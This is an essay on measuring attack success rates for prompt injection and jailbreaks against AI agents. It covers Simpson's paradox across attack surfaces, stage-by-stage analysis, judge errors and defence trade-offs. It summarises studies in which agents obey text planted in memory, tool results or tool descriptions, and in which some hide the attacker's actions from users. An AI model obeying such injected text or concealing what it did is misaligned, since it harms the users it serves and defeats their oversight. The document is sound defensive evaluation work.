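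To compute the final interval, the tester should resample whole scenarios, each with all its restarts, because restarts from one scenario share an injection. Every saved state should have the same number of continuations, or states with more continuations will count for too much. The tester can also check the restarts against the full runs. If the second agent obeyed the injected text in 3 of the 12 full runs that reached that stage but in 120 of the 180 restarts, restoring the saved state has probably changed how the agent behaves.

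## How the attack surface confounds comparisons

A plan like this measures a single system. Comparing two systems is harder because testers often attack them through different mixes of surfaces, and attacks may succeed far more often on one surface than on another.

This can cause three problems. The first is confounding, where one system looks worse because it faced more attacks on the surfaces where attacks usually work. The second is effect modification, where the difference between the systems depends on the surface. This dependence is a real property of the systems, but a single number hides it. The third is selection after treatment, which occurs when a tester compares only the runs that got past a certain point, and the system or defence under test influenced which runs did.

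### A reversal

Suppose that a tester attacks two systems 100 times each, partly through stored memory and partly through tool results, and that the measured rates are the true ones.

| | Memory | Tool results | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 8 of 80 (10%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| System B | 1 of 20 (5%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 41 of 100 (41%) |

System B is safer on each surface, but its overall ASR is twice as high because 80 of its 100 runs used the surface where both systems are weak. This is Simpson's paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* defines as an association that appears, disappears or reverses when a population is divided into groups.

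*Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014) describes an early example of this problem, a Danish study from 1882 that compared doctors' deaths with the number expected from the death rates of other men of the same age. Of the doctors, 341 had died. National death rates predicted 301 deaths, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. Separate rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside predicted 392, so doctors looked healthier than their neighbours. The predictions differed because doctors had spent about 80% of the years studied in Copenhagen or the towns, where death rates were higher.

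### Wang's results by surface

*Kill-Chain Canaries* shows how much the mix of surfaces can matter in a real test. These are Wang's counts of successful attacks on text surfaces, without defences:

| Scenario | DeepSeek | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-mini | Each Claude model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text planted in memory | 0 of 24 | 12 of 12 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 20 |
| Web page, relayed between two agents | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
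| Tool result | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 20 |
| Attempt to gain higher privileges | 1 of 28 | 0 of 28 | 1 of 36 | 0 of 20 |
| All runs pooled | 25% | 50% | 3% | 0% |
| Average of the four rates | 51% | 75% | 4% | 0% |

Wang reports an overall rate of 53% for GPT-4o-mini from 60 runs, four more than the table by scenario contains. Four extra successes would account for the difference.

DeepSeek's rate doubles when every scenario counts equally. The pooled figure is lower because 52 of DeepSeek's 68 runs came from the memory and privilege scenarios, where almost every attack on it failed. The privilege scenario made up half of GPT-4o-mini's runs but a quarter of each Claude model's. Weighting the scenarios equally changes the size of the gaps between models here, but not their ranking.

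The table also shows strong effect modification by attack surface. GPT-4o-mini is far more vulnerable than DeepSeek to text planted in memory, but the two are equally vulnerable to attacks through web pages and tool results. On this evidence, an operator whose agents have no stored memory would gain no protection by choosing DeepSeek.

But the scenarios differ in more than their attack surface. Wang attributes the near-zero rates in the privilege scenario mainly to the attack text, which asked for two openly hostile steps. Wang also suggests that DeepSeek trusts stored memory less than live tool results. DeepSeek also read the text from memory in the two-agent scenario, though, so the use of memory can't by itself explain the difference.

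### Direct standardisation

To compare systems fairly, a tester can calculate what each one's ASR would have been with the same mix of surfaces. This is direct standardisation, which Keiding and Clayton trace to an 1844 paper by the actuary Neison, who recalculated the average age at death in different districts as if each had London's age distribution. For attacks, the formula is

standardised ASR = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ,

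where *p*ⱼ is the system's ASR on surface *j* and *w*ⱼ is that surface's share of attacks in the chosen mix. The weights add up to 1 and are the same for every system. With equal weights, system A has a standardised ASR of 35% and system B has 27.5%. System B comes out ahead with any weights, because it is safer on both surfaces.

The choice of weights changes the level a great deal, as two of Wang's models show:

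| Weights | DeepSeek | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Wang's own mix of runs for each model | 25% | 50% |
| Equal weights for the four scenarios | 51% | 75% |
| 80% tool results, 20% planted memory | 80% | 100% |
| 20% tool results, 80% planted memory | 20% | 100% |

The first row depends on how many runs Wang happened to make of each kind. Equal weighting applies the same weights to both models, but few deployments receive a quarter of their attacks through each scenario. An operator who wants to predict the share of attacks that will succeed should take the weights from the deployment, for example from logs of where hostile text has appeared.

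Deployment weights estimated from last year's attacks may become inaccurate once attackers find the weakest surface, since they can choose which one to attack. The highest success rate on any reachable surface is a better guide to the risk from a determined attacker than an average. The mix of attack types also affects the ASR. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, classify injections by how their text is constructed, separately from how it is delivered, and find that attackers in an adaptive competition favoured mechanisms that common benchmarks under-represent. If those attacks work better, a benchmark that under-represents them will give too low an ASR even when its surfaces are weighted correctly.

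Standardisation also can't make up for having too few runs on a surface. Suppose 90% of attacks on system A will arrive through tool results. Its standardised ASR is 55%, but nearly all of that comes from the 20 tool runs, so the standard error is about 10 percentage points. About 25 runs drawn from the deployment's mix would have been as precise as the 100 runs actually made. Keiding and Clayton describe a study of rare cancers that dealt with this problem by standardising the rates from a fitted model instead of the raw rates, which makes the result less variable if the model is right.

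### Giving every system the same attacks

A better solution is to test every system with the same attacks on every surface. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) did this for 13 models in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*. They put identical hostile text either in a tool's output or in its description, which tells the model what the tool does, and kept the user's task and the attacker's goal the same.

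Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (45%) changed order between the two surfaces, tool outputs and tool descriptions. If the two rankings were unrelated, about half of the pairs would change order, so a model's rank on one surface barely predicted its rank on the other. Gemini-3-Flash had an average attack success rate of 8.8% through tool outputs and 74.6% through tool descriptions. GPT-4.1 had an average rate of 54.9% through tool outputs and 6.8% through tool descriptions.

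Every model faced the same mix of surfaces, so the mix can't bias this comparison, but which model looks safer depends on the weight given to each surface. Gemini-3-Flash has the lower standardised ASR if more than about 60% of attacks arrive through tool outputs; otherwise GPT-4.1 does. A tester should report the ASR for both surfaces and let the operator apply the weights.

Even with identical text, a difference between surfaces may come from an earlier stage. A model sees a tool's description whether or not it uses the tool, but sees the tool's output only after calling it. GPT-5.4 followed none of 403 attacks through tool outputs, which could mean that it resisted them all or that it seldom called the tool. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, reduced this problem by using only places that agents reliably read. They ran each coding task three times without an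 attack and kept the files that the agent opened every time. An agent using GPT-5.4 still followed the same instruction 2.6 times as often in a documentation file as in a code or data file. Exposure can't easily explain a difference that large, although Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it still varied somewhat between runs.

A fully crossed design is not always possible. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models with 40 tasks and 56 attacks, but could run an attack only on tasks that had a suitable place to put it. Coverage also varied by model, from 94 undefended runs for Gemini-3-Flash-Preview to 1,977 for another model. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview had an ASR of 20.2% in the main results and 53.0% in a separate test with 20 of the attacks. Its place in the main ranking is therefore weak evidence of how it compares with models that faced nearly the full set.

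Using identical text on every surface isolates the effect of the surface, but it may understate the risk on surfaces where tailored wording would work better, because a real attacker would adapt the text to each surface. Sakib and colleagues used one main template and found that the attacker's goal changed the models' relative vulnerability even more than the surface did.

If a tester can't run every combination, assigning surfaces to runs at random removes systematic differences in the mix of surfaces between systems. With 20 or 30 runs per system, chance can still leave the mix uneven, so it is better to fix the number of runs per surface and randomise which tasks and attacks go with each. For a new model, a few paired trials can show which surface to test first. In a reanalysis, Sakib and colleagues compared the results of five attacks on both surfaces, then used the surface where more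 of them succeeded. This recovered 73% of the gap between testing only tool outputs and always testing the more vulnerable surface.

### Defences that miss the channel

A defence may protect one surface and do nothing for another, so its apparent value depends on where the tester attacks. Sakib and colleagues compared three defences on a set of banking tasks, pooling three models:

| Defence | ASR, tool output | ASR, tool description | User tasks completed |
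|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeat the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Mark untrusted text with delimiters | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Withhold some tools | 0% | 0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the user's request cut the first rate by more than 40% but did not lower the second. Withholding tools stopped every attack, perhaps partly because it also removed the poisoned tool, but the agents completed less than half as many tasks.

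Even in a matched design, a defence can lower the ASR by making the agent less able to complete ordinary tasks. *DEFENSE COMPOSER* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 65 combinations of defences, as well as an undefended agent, on the same tasks and attacks. One combination of four defences had an ASR of 0% but completed only 5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 80% for the undefended agent. A combination of two defences had an ASR of 0.4% and completed 77.5% of ordinary tasks.

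Wang tested a filter that scans text before an agent writes it to memory, a detector that inspects the agent's outgoing tool queries, delimiters around untrusted text, and all three together. Wang reports that every attack on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek still succeeded in the tool-result and two-agent scenarios, whichever defence was on. Wang argues that each defence was applied in the wrong place. For instance, the hostile text was in what the agent received, which the detector doesn't check.

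This explanation fits the detector well, and the detector also made no difference when the text was in a PDF. The explanation fits the delimiters less well. Wang says they failed because they mark documents and the attack came through tool results, but the paper describes them as marking tool results. If that description is right, the delimiters failed even though they covered the channel the attack used.

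The results for the memory filter conflict more clearly. On PDFs it stopped all 12 attacks in the tests Wang reports. Six of these were against DeepSeek, which had carried out all six attacks of the same kind without a defence, so the filter's effect there is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.002). Yet the filter reportedly stopped nothing in the two-agent web scenario, where the first agent also had to write the text to memory before the second could read it. Wang attributes the filter's failure to testers being able to plant text in memory without passing through it, but that applies to a different scenario. The filter looks for keywords, so it may have matched the text in the PDFs and missed the text on the web page. One of the results may also be misreported. Eight runs for each combination of four defences, two models and two scenarios would make 128, but the paper counts only 80 attacked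 text runs with defences. The filter's value against web pages is unknown until someone reruns it on both surfaces with the same text.

### The trap at later stages

Stage models make it easy to compare systems at each stage, but selection distorts these comparisons most. Suppose a tester launches 100 weak attacks and 100 strong ones. Weak attacks that reach the second stage succeed there 20% of the time, and strong ones succeed 80% of the time. A new defence at the first stage stops every weak attack and none of the strong ones.

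| | Attacks that arrive | Attacks that succeed | Success among all 200 | Success given arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the defence | 200 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| With the defence | 100 | 80 | 40% | 80% |

As with the earlier filter for clumsy and subtle injections, the second stage only appears to have become more vulnerable.

Randomising which runs get the defence would not help. As *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models* explains for medical trials, treatment becomes associated with other risk factors among patients who survive to a given time, even if the two were unrelated at the start.

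If the defence only ever stops attacks, the 100 attacks that reach the second stage with it would also have reached that stage without it, and the tester can put bounds on how often they would have succeeded. Without the defence, 200 attacks reached the second stage and 100 succeeded. Those successes could have included all of the 100 attacks that the defence lets through, or none of them, so the second-stage success rate for these attacks was between 0% and 100% before the defence. The tester therefore cannot tell whether the 80% measured afterwards is a rise or a fall. If the defence had stopped only 20 of the 200 attacks, the same reasoning would put the earlier rate between 44% and 56%. Comparisons at later stages are thus much safer when the earlier stages let nearly everything through.

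Published papers often calculate a stage's success rate using only the attacks that reached that stage. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) measures how often hostile text gets into an agent's memory and, when it does, how often it affects a later session. Multiplying the two rates gives a valid estimate for the whole chain. The second rate alone is a poor basis for ranking agents, because an agent that lets only the most persuasive text into memory may score badly on it.

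*ASPI* (2026), which studies attacks that arrive when an agent asks its user to clarify a request, partly corrects for this confound. One of its comparisons uses only the 68 groups of test cases in which all ten models asked for clarification, so every model is compared on the same cases at that stage. The result applies only to requests that prompt every model to ask, which may be the vaguest ones, and adding another model could shrink the set of cases further.

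Replaying only successful attacks causes a related problem. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had worked on agents in one program and replayed them in two others, Claude Code and Codex CLI, where 102 of 456 (22%) worked again. Some of this drop could occur even if the programs were equally vulnerable. If every attempt had an independent 40% chance of success in every program, only 40% of the successful attacks would work again. The result therefore doesn't show that the other programs are 78% safer. The replay also left out attacks that had failed in the first program but might have worked in the others. Replaying a random sample of all the attacks, with some replayed in the original program as well, would separate these effects.

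### What statistical models can and can't repair

When the runs already exist and the surfaces are uneven, a regression can adjust for the unevenness. Sakib and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with terms for the model, surface, type of task and attacker's goal. They then let the effect of the surface differ by model, which improved the fit far more than chance could explain. (The paper gives two different values for the test statistic, but both are very large.) *Helpful to a Fault* similarly gave each goal its own baseline hazard.

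Logistic regression cannot give finite estimates for a model like DeepSeek, where every attack failed on one surface and every attack succeeded on another, unless the analyst adds a penalty or prior. Its odds ratios can also change when an analyst pools surfaces, even without confounding. Suppose system C's ASR is 10% on one surface and 50% on another, system D's is 50% and 90%, and each system's attacks are split equally between the two surfaces. The odds of success are nine times as high for D on either surface, but the pooled rates of 30% and 70% give an odds ratio of only 5.4. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* warns that hazard ratios behave similarly. Differences in ASR avoid this problem. In this example, the difference is 40 percentage points both on each surface and overall. It is therefore better to convert the regression's results back into standardised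 rates before comparing systems.

A hierarchical model would help little with DeepSeek. If the model gives the 51% average the weight of ten runs, its estimate for planted memory rises from 0% to 15%, and its estimate for tool results falls from 100% to 73%. The surfaces differ so much that a model fitted to the data should pool them very little. Its prediction for a fifth, untested surface would then allow almost any rate.

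A regression cannot adjust for something the tester did not record, such as how persuasive each attack was. A sensitivity analysis estimates how large such a hidden difference would have to be to explain the result. For example, system E has an ASR of 30% and system F has 50%. If persuasive attacks succeed 80% of the time on either system and others succeed 20% of the time, persuasive attacks would have to make up half of F's attacks but only a sixth of E's to explain the gap. A tester could dismiss that difference if both sets of attacks were drawn from the same pool, but not if they came from separate red-team exercises.

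A biased comparison can still support a conclusion if the direction of the bias is known. In INFUSE, adding firm instructions to ignore injected text left an ASR of 14.3%, while two separate guard models left about 44%. But for four of the five AI models, the researchers tested the instructions on only seven of the ten tasks. The three missing tasks had much lower success rates in the main results, averaging 22% compared with 43% for the other seven. The uneven coverage therefore probably made the instructions look less effective than they were, so it is unlikely to explain their advantage over the guard models.

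### When pooling is legitimate

Pooling results across surfaces is safe for comparing two systems if both faced the same mix of surfaces and attacks. If that mix also matches the deployment, the pooled result predicts real use. Pooling is also harmless if the surface doesn't affect the ASR, but a small test can rarely establish this. Even the Claude models' result of 0 of 20 in each of Wang's scenarios is consistent with a true rate of up to 16% on any one surface.

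Pooling can also be right when the surfaces differ, if the system itself determines which one an attack uses. Suppose the tester had instead put hostile text in both memory and tool results in every run, and system A usually consulted its memory while system B usually called a tool. With the same counts as before, the pooled rates of 20% and 41% would now give the right comparison for someone choosing between the systems for those tasks. System A would be safer in use because it tends to avoid the more dangerous channel, and adjusting for surface would remove that advantage.

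The review *Causal inference* describes a medical version of this. A drug appears to reduce survival overall but to increase it within each group. The separate results are correct if the groups are men and women. But if patients are grouped by high or low blood pressure after treatment, the drug may have influenced which group they are in, and separating the groups can hide part of its effect. In *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox, Lord's paradox*, Arah (2008) treats the choice between the combined and separate tables as a causal question that statistical criteria can't settle. For an agent, the tester can often settle it by logging which surfaces carried hostile text in each run and which ones the agent opened.

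## Which red-team conclusions change when stages are measured

Red teams mostly use success rates to compare things, such as two models, a system before and after a defence, or a new attack and an old one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many of these comparisons don't support the conclusions people draw from them.

A clinical trial can't fairly compare two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another, however many patients take part, because the two rates estimate different quantities. An attack success rate (ASR) is also an estimate, so a tester has to define what it estimates by specifying what counts as success, which attack goals the test samples, and the conditions, such as the attacker's access and number of tries. Two ASRs can be compared if the underlying quantities are worth comparing (conceptual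 coherence) and the tests measure them accurately (measurement validity).

### Tries and judges

In one published comparison, a new jailbreak method had an attack success rate of 89% on a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an older method. But the new method drew 392 responses to each request and counted the best one, while the older method got a single response. With 392 tries, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

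Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of that study, drawing 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of 49 sampling settings. About 20% of single responses succeeded under most settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with the temperature. A higher temperature made many requests less likely to succeed. It also moved others from almost no chance of success to a small one, which made at least one success in 49 tries much more likely.

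Llama 2 7B received 160 requests with no jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model with about as many tries, and many of the others scored below 60%. The figures are only roughly comparable because the two studies used different judges. Still, if a jailbreak succeeds no more often than repeating the request without it, its success rate doesn't show that it helps.

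*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight jailbreak methods on three small models with 50 requests each. One method translates the request into a language with little training data. Its attack success rate was 96.0% (144 of 150) when success meant that the response contained no stock refusal phrase, 62.7% according to a trained classifier, and 2.7% (4 of 150) when a Qwen3 model judged whether the response was specific and convincing. The method ranked first of eight by the first two measures and last by the third. In a check of 50 responses from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English, which explains much of the gap.

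The keyword check is better understood as measuring whether the model avoids refusing, and the Qwen3 judge as measuring a second stage, whether it gives a useful answer. Nearly all the translated requests reached the first stage and almost none reached the second. The classifier doesn't clearly measure a stage between these two. Another method, which wraps the request in a story, had no successes in 150 cases according to the classifier but 56 according to the Qwen3 judge.

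Giving two methods the same limit on tries also reversed their ranking on one model. A method that repeatedly rewrites the request had succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 responses per request, while the story method had succeeded on 32% with one. When both could draw up to five, the rewriting method fell to 16% and the story method rose to 66%. The change also cut the rewriting method from five starting points to one, which may explain part of the reversal.

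A single test can also miss a weakness that repeated tests reveal. When asked once, Llama 2 complied with none of the 50 plain requests by any of the three measures. After 100 tries per request, the Qwen3 judge classified at least one response as a success for 50% of the requests, while the researchers estimated about 42% from an informal reading. The 50% is approximate because nobody has validated the Qwen3 judge on these responses.

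### Which system is safer

Two systems can have the same ASR under the same attacks but pose very different risks. Suppose an attack must put hostile text into a system's memory and then get an agent to act on it. A tester runs 200 attacks on each of two systems, G and H.

| System | Attacks | Text entered memory | Attack executed | First-stage rate | Second-stage rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
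| G | 200 | 50 | 40 | 25% | 80% | 20% |
| H | 200 | 160 | 40 | 80% | 25% | 20% |

An attacker who can write to memory directly, perhaps through a compromised employee account, skips the first stage. The risk is then 80% for G and 25% for H.

H is the more dangerous system if the attacker has to start from the beginning, but hostile text stays in memory and an agent reads it in five separate sessions. If the attack succeeds independently in each session at the second-stage rate, the risk of at least one success is 0.25 × (1 − 0.2⁵), or 25%, for G, and 0.8 × (1 − 0.75⁵), or 61%, for H. Both systems have an ASR of 20%, so an operator who saw only that figure would have no reason to prefer either, even though the right choice depends on who can write to memory and how long text stays there.

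The 80% figure for G is right only if text planted directly in memory would work as well as text that got there by passing the first stage. It may not, because G's first stage may let through only the most persuasive attacks. If none of the 150 blocked attacks would have worked from memory, the second-stage rate over all 200 would be 20%, and if all of them would have worked, it would be 95%. The same limits for H are 20% and 40%. The tester could find out where G falls within its range by planting the blocked texts in memory, or by giving the two roles to different models, as Wang did in the relay experiment.

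Judge errors can make systems with the same true ASR look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the measured ASR is 46% for one and 60% for the other. Those figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the successes against the first system and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a published case where the choice of judge changed which model looked safer. One jailbreak had an ASR of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge.

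In a study of agents' abilities, ranking models by stages reached gave a different order from ranking them by puzzles solved. Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reveree*, tested nine models on 88 puzzles that require working out how a compiled program behaves and recovering a hidden string. They recorded which of eight stages each run reached. OpenAI's Codex solved the fewest puzzles (44.7%) but reached the most stages on average (62.1%). Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most puzzles (62.4%) and reached 56.3% of the stages on average. Each model had only one try per puzzle, so the exact order is uncertain. Someone choosing a model to assist a human analyst might reasonably prefer the one that gets furthest on average, while someone who needs finished answers would want the one that solves the most puzzles.

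### Which defence works

The defence with the lowest ASR may have achieved it by stopping the agent from working. *CT0* (2026) compares guards for an agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. Without a guard, 16 of 64 attacks succeeded. A filter that matches fixed text patterns cut this to zero, but the agent then completed only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 without the filter. One of the model-based guards let two attacks through, but when there were no attacks, the agent completed 22 of 32 tasks with it and 23 without a guard. The difference between zero and two successful attacks in 64 could easily be chance, but the pattern filter clearly reduced the number of tasks the agent completed.

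Cumulative incidence for each ending would show how many attacks the filter blocked and how many never got a chance because the agent stopped.

Counting runs without an attack as attacked runs causes a different error. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) trains web agents against a model that decides during each run whether to inject hostile text. Three versions of this attacker did so in 66.5% to 81.0% of runs. Across all runs nominally under attack, the trained agent's task completion was 23.85 percentage points lower than in clean runs. In the runs with an injection request, it was 31.88 points lower. The first figure doesn't isolate the effect of an injection because it includes runs without one, and the second may overstate the effect because easy tasks can end before the attacker acts, which leaves harder tasks among the attacked runs.

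### Where to put the next defence

For systems G and H, the best place for a new defence depends on the form the improvement takes. A defence that halves the rate at either stage halves the ASR. A defence that takes off ten percentage points does more at the stage that already has the lower rate:

| Ten-point cut | New ASR for G | New ASR for H |
|---|---|---|
| At the first stage | 0.15 × 0.80 = 12% | 0.70 × 0.25 = 17.5% |
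| At the second stage | 0.25 × 0.70 = 17.5% | 0.80 × 0.15 = 12% |

The stage that lets through the most attacks is not necessarily the best one to fix. However, a ten-point cut is harder to achieve at a stage where the rate is already low. Going from 25% to 15% means stopping 40% of the attacks that now get through, while going from 80% to 70% means stopping 12.5% of them. If attackers can write to memory directly, improving the first stage won't stop those attacks.

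*When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, September 2026), a review of security in multi-agent systems, warns that blocking one transition doesn't protect the system while another path to the same harm remains open. Suppose every successful attack on H goes through memory, and an engineer blocks all untrusted text from memory. The chain predicts an ASR of zero. But if the same hostile text can also reach the second agent in a tool result, and that agent obeys it 15% of the time, the ASR falls only from 20% to 15%.

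For studies that make claims about where to put a defence, Yang and colleagues recommend recording which event supplied the input to which later event, then testing the suspected path by replaying the run with a link removed. The replay matters because a record of dependencies doesn't prove that removing a link would have prevented the harm.

Benkraouda and colleagues' results show that the fix a diagnosis suggests may do little. Half of the failed runs had exhausted their budget, but raising it solved only 14% of the failures they retried with Opus 4.7 and 10% of those with GPT-5. On the harder set of puzzles, the stage record had pointed to a different problem. About 76% of the solved runs recognised the program's main algorithm, compared with 46% of the unsolved ones.

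### Whether a model resisted or failed to act

ASR can be zero because the agent asks questions instead of acting. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which tests a defence on AgentDojo, reports no successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default instructions. In the logs, the agent often put off financial actions because it treated its information as incomplete. The researchers therefore told it that it had enough information and should not ask for clarification. Without that change, attacks that failed because the agent hesitated would have been counted as stopped by the defence.

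In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests to eight models, both in plain form and rewritten with jailbreaks. The overall rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% with jailbreaks, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. These models may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand the rewritten requests, or the judge that scored their answers may have failed to understand them. The paper states that its results can't distinguish these explanations. Recording whether the model decoded the request, whether it refused and whether it gave a relevant answer would separate the first two.

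The judge's error rates also raise doubts about the absolute figures. Against human labels, the judge missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If it had flagged safe responses that often on the benchmark, even a model that gave only safe responses would have appeared unsafe 37.9% of the time, far above both overall rates. Its error rates must therefore have been different on the benchmark, so applying the rates measured against human labels would not correct the results.

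Much of the confusion between resistance and inaction comes from using the term "attack success rate" (ASR) for several different stages. *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (2026) defines the ASR as the share of tests in which the agent attempts the attacker's action. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) counts both partial and complete execution, and excludes runs in which the agent was not capable of reaching the hostile content. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if the agent achieves the attacker's exact goal, so a transfer to the wrong account is a failed attack. Suppose that in 100 runs, 20 agents get lost before they reach the hostile content, 30 begin the attacker's action and 10 of those complete it. The ASR is 30% by the first definition, 37.5% (30 of 80) by the second and 10% by the third.

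*RedTeamCUA* (2025) avoids some of this ambiguity by reporting the rate of attempts next to the rate of completed attacks. A gap between the two suggests that the agent was incompetent, as in WASP. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues describe such a run in INFUSE. During a database task, Gemini-2.5-Flash issued commands in line with the injected instruction, so a language-model judge labeled the run compromised. A program that checked the results found no altered credentials, leaked files or attacker-controlled changes. The judge could be right about an intermediate stage and the program about the last one.

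### Whether anyone would notice

A multi-state model can continue past the harmful action. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, follow successful injections one step further, to the agent's final reply to the user. A success is overt if the reply reveals the injected action and covert if it doesn't. Every success is one or the other, so

ASR = covert success rate + overt success rate.

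One study tested several attacks on four models, using all 949 combinations of user task and attacker's goal in AgentDojo. Two attacks on Llama 3.3 70B had nearly identical attack success rates of 32.14% and 32.46%, but their covert success rates were 2.63% and 23.81%, so the agent concealed about 8% of the first attack's successes and 73% of the second's. If the successes were fraudulent payments, a bank might have a chance to reverse most of those from the first attack, but in most of those from the second, the customer would have received a normal answer to their question.

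Whether a successful attack is covert or overt seems to depend on what the agent does after the attack, because the final reply tends to describe whatever the agent did last. Lee and colleagues sorted the steps of 2,087 successful runs into work on the user's task, work on the attacker's task and the final reply. In 67.7% of covert successes, the agent went back to the user's task before replying, while in 70.9% of overt ones it replied straight after the attacker's task.

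Some defences look quite different by this measure. The results below are for the same attack on two models:

| Model | Defence | ASR | Covert success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 38.5% | 17.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Repeat the user's request | 18.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | None | 55.4% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Tell the agent to ignore instructions in tool results | 56.9% | 21.0% |

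Repeating the user's request halved GPT-4o-mini's attack success rate (ASR), but nearly all of the reduction was in attacks that the user might have noticed. The fall in covert successes was small enough to be due to chance. For Qwen3-235B, the warning did not lower the ASR but cut covert successes by about 40%. Someone who looked only at the ASR would keep the repeated request and discard the warning.

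A language model labeled each reply by whether it disclosed the attack, and Lee and colleagues checked a sample of these labels against human labels. The labels describe the text of the reply, so they don't establish that real users would read and understand the disclosure. Disclosure also comes too late when the action can't be undone. Users may still discover a covert success, for instance through a bank alert or later in a longer conversation.

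### Objections to measuring stages

A defender may care only about the worst case. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that more than 400 people in a public competition made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and broke every model at least once. If every system can be broken, an average rate at some middle stage may seem irrelevant. Chouldechova and colleagues also accept that red teaming often serves to prove that a failure is possible, which doesn't require rates.

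At least one attack succeeded against each of the 13 models, so knowing that a model can be broken doesn't help anyone choose between them. The number of successful attacks, however, differed sharply. Defenders who assume that hostile text will get in also need the rates for the later stages. A rate adds little when a control is supposed to be absolute. If a program is meant to block every payment to an unknown account, one payment that gets through is enough to show that it doesn't work.

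Transition probabilities also change as attackers adapt. CAISI argues that evaluations have to keep changing for this reason. It reports that attacks developed against the more robust models often worked on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. A transition probability measured with weak attacks can therefore be much too low.

The same is true of the ASR, which is the product of those probabilities. The stages at least let a tester estimate what would happen if attackers improved at one of them. If attackers learn to pass the first stage every time and the second-stage rate stays the same, the ASR rises from 20% to 80% for G and to 25% for H. If they learn to pass only the second stage every time, it rises to 25% for G and 80% for H. Real attackers may improve at both stages, or give up some success at one to gain more at the other, so these scenarios don't set limits on the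 ASR. Any published rate should come with the date, the set of attacks and the effort that went into them.

A vendor could make its product look good by defining several easy early stages and advertising that it stops 95% of attacks "before the critical phase", or by reporting only a conditional rate that happens to be low. Extra stages can't change the ASR, because the intermediate counts cancel when the stage rates are multiplied. Reporting the number of attacks at the start and verified harms at the end therefore limits how much the other figures can mislead. Testers should also fix the rules for entering each stage before they see the results.

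When a rule for judging attacks uses a cutoff, the tester can show how the results change with other cutoffs. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) does this for agents that analyse databases. An attack meant to plant a false figure succeeds if the agent's answer is within 10% of the attacker's number, and one meant to waste resources succeeds if the agent uses more than five times the normal amount. The paper varies both cutoffs. For attacks that hijack the agent, it reports how many reached each level of harm, so readers can apply a stricter standard.

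Recording stages often takes less work than it seems. Benkraouda and colleagues used scripts for the four stages that leave a mechanical trace, such as running a particular tool, and a language model mainly for the four that require understanding. In 15 runs that one of the researchers checked, the scripts matched the human labels in all 60 decisions and the language model matched them in 53 of 60. In the multi-agent review, researchers already observed complete traces of each run in 20 of the 44 evaluations. Failing to keep detailed logs can also create work, as when Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the existing records were too coarse to reanalyse.

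For some decisions, the ASR is enough. A developer who reruns the same attacks on each new version only to check whether things have got worse can start with the overall rate and look at stages when it changes. Stages also add little when the ASR is very high. If 90% of attacks pass every stage, each stage must let through at least 90% of the attacks that reach it, so none is a strong barrier. A low ASR is much more ambiguous, since an ASR of 1% could come from one strong barrier or several weak ones. However, later stages also have the fewest observations when the ASR is low.

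### What a stage-level study should report

Yang and colleagues reviewed 197 works on multi-agent security, including 44 whose main contribution was an evaluation. Thirteen of the 44 calculated their own attack success rate (ASR), with different units and definitions of success. Yang and colleagues ask researchers to put the unit in the metric's name, as in "per-run ASR" or "per-message ASR", and to define the event they count. The unit can greatly change the result. Suppose agents exchange 20 messages in each of ten runs, and five of the runs each contain one message that causes harm. The per-run ASR is 50% and the per-message ASR is 2.5% (5 of 200).

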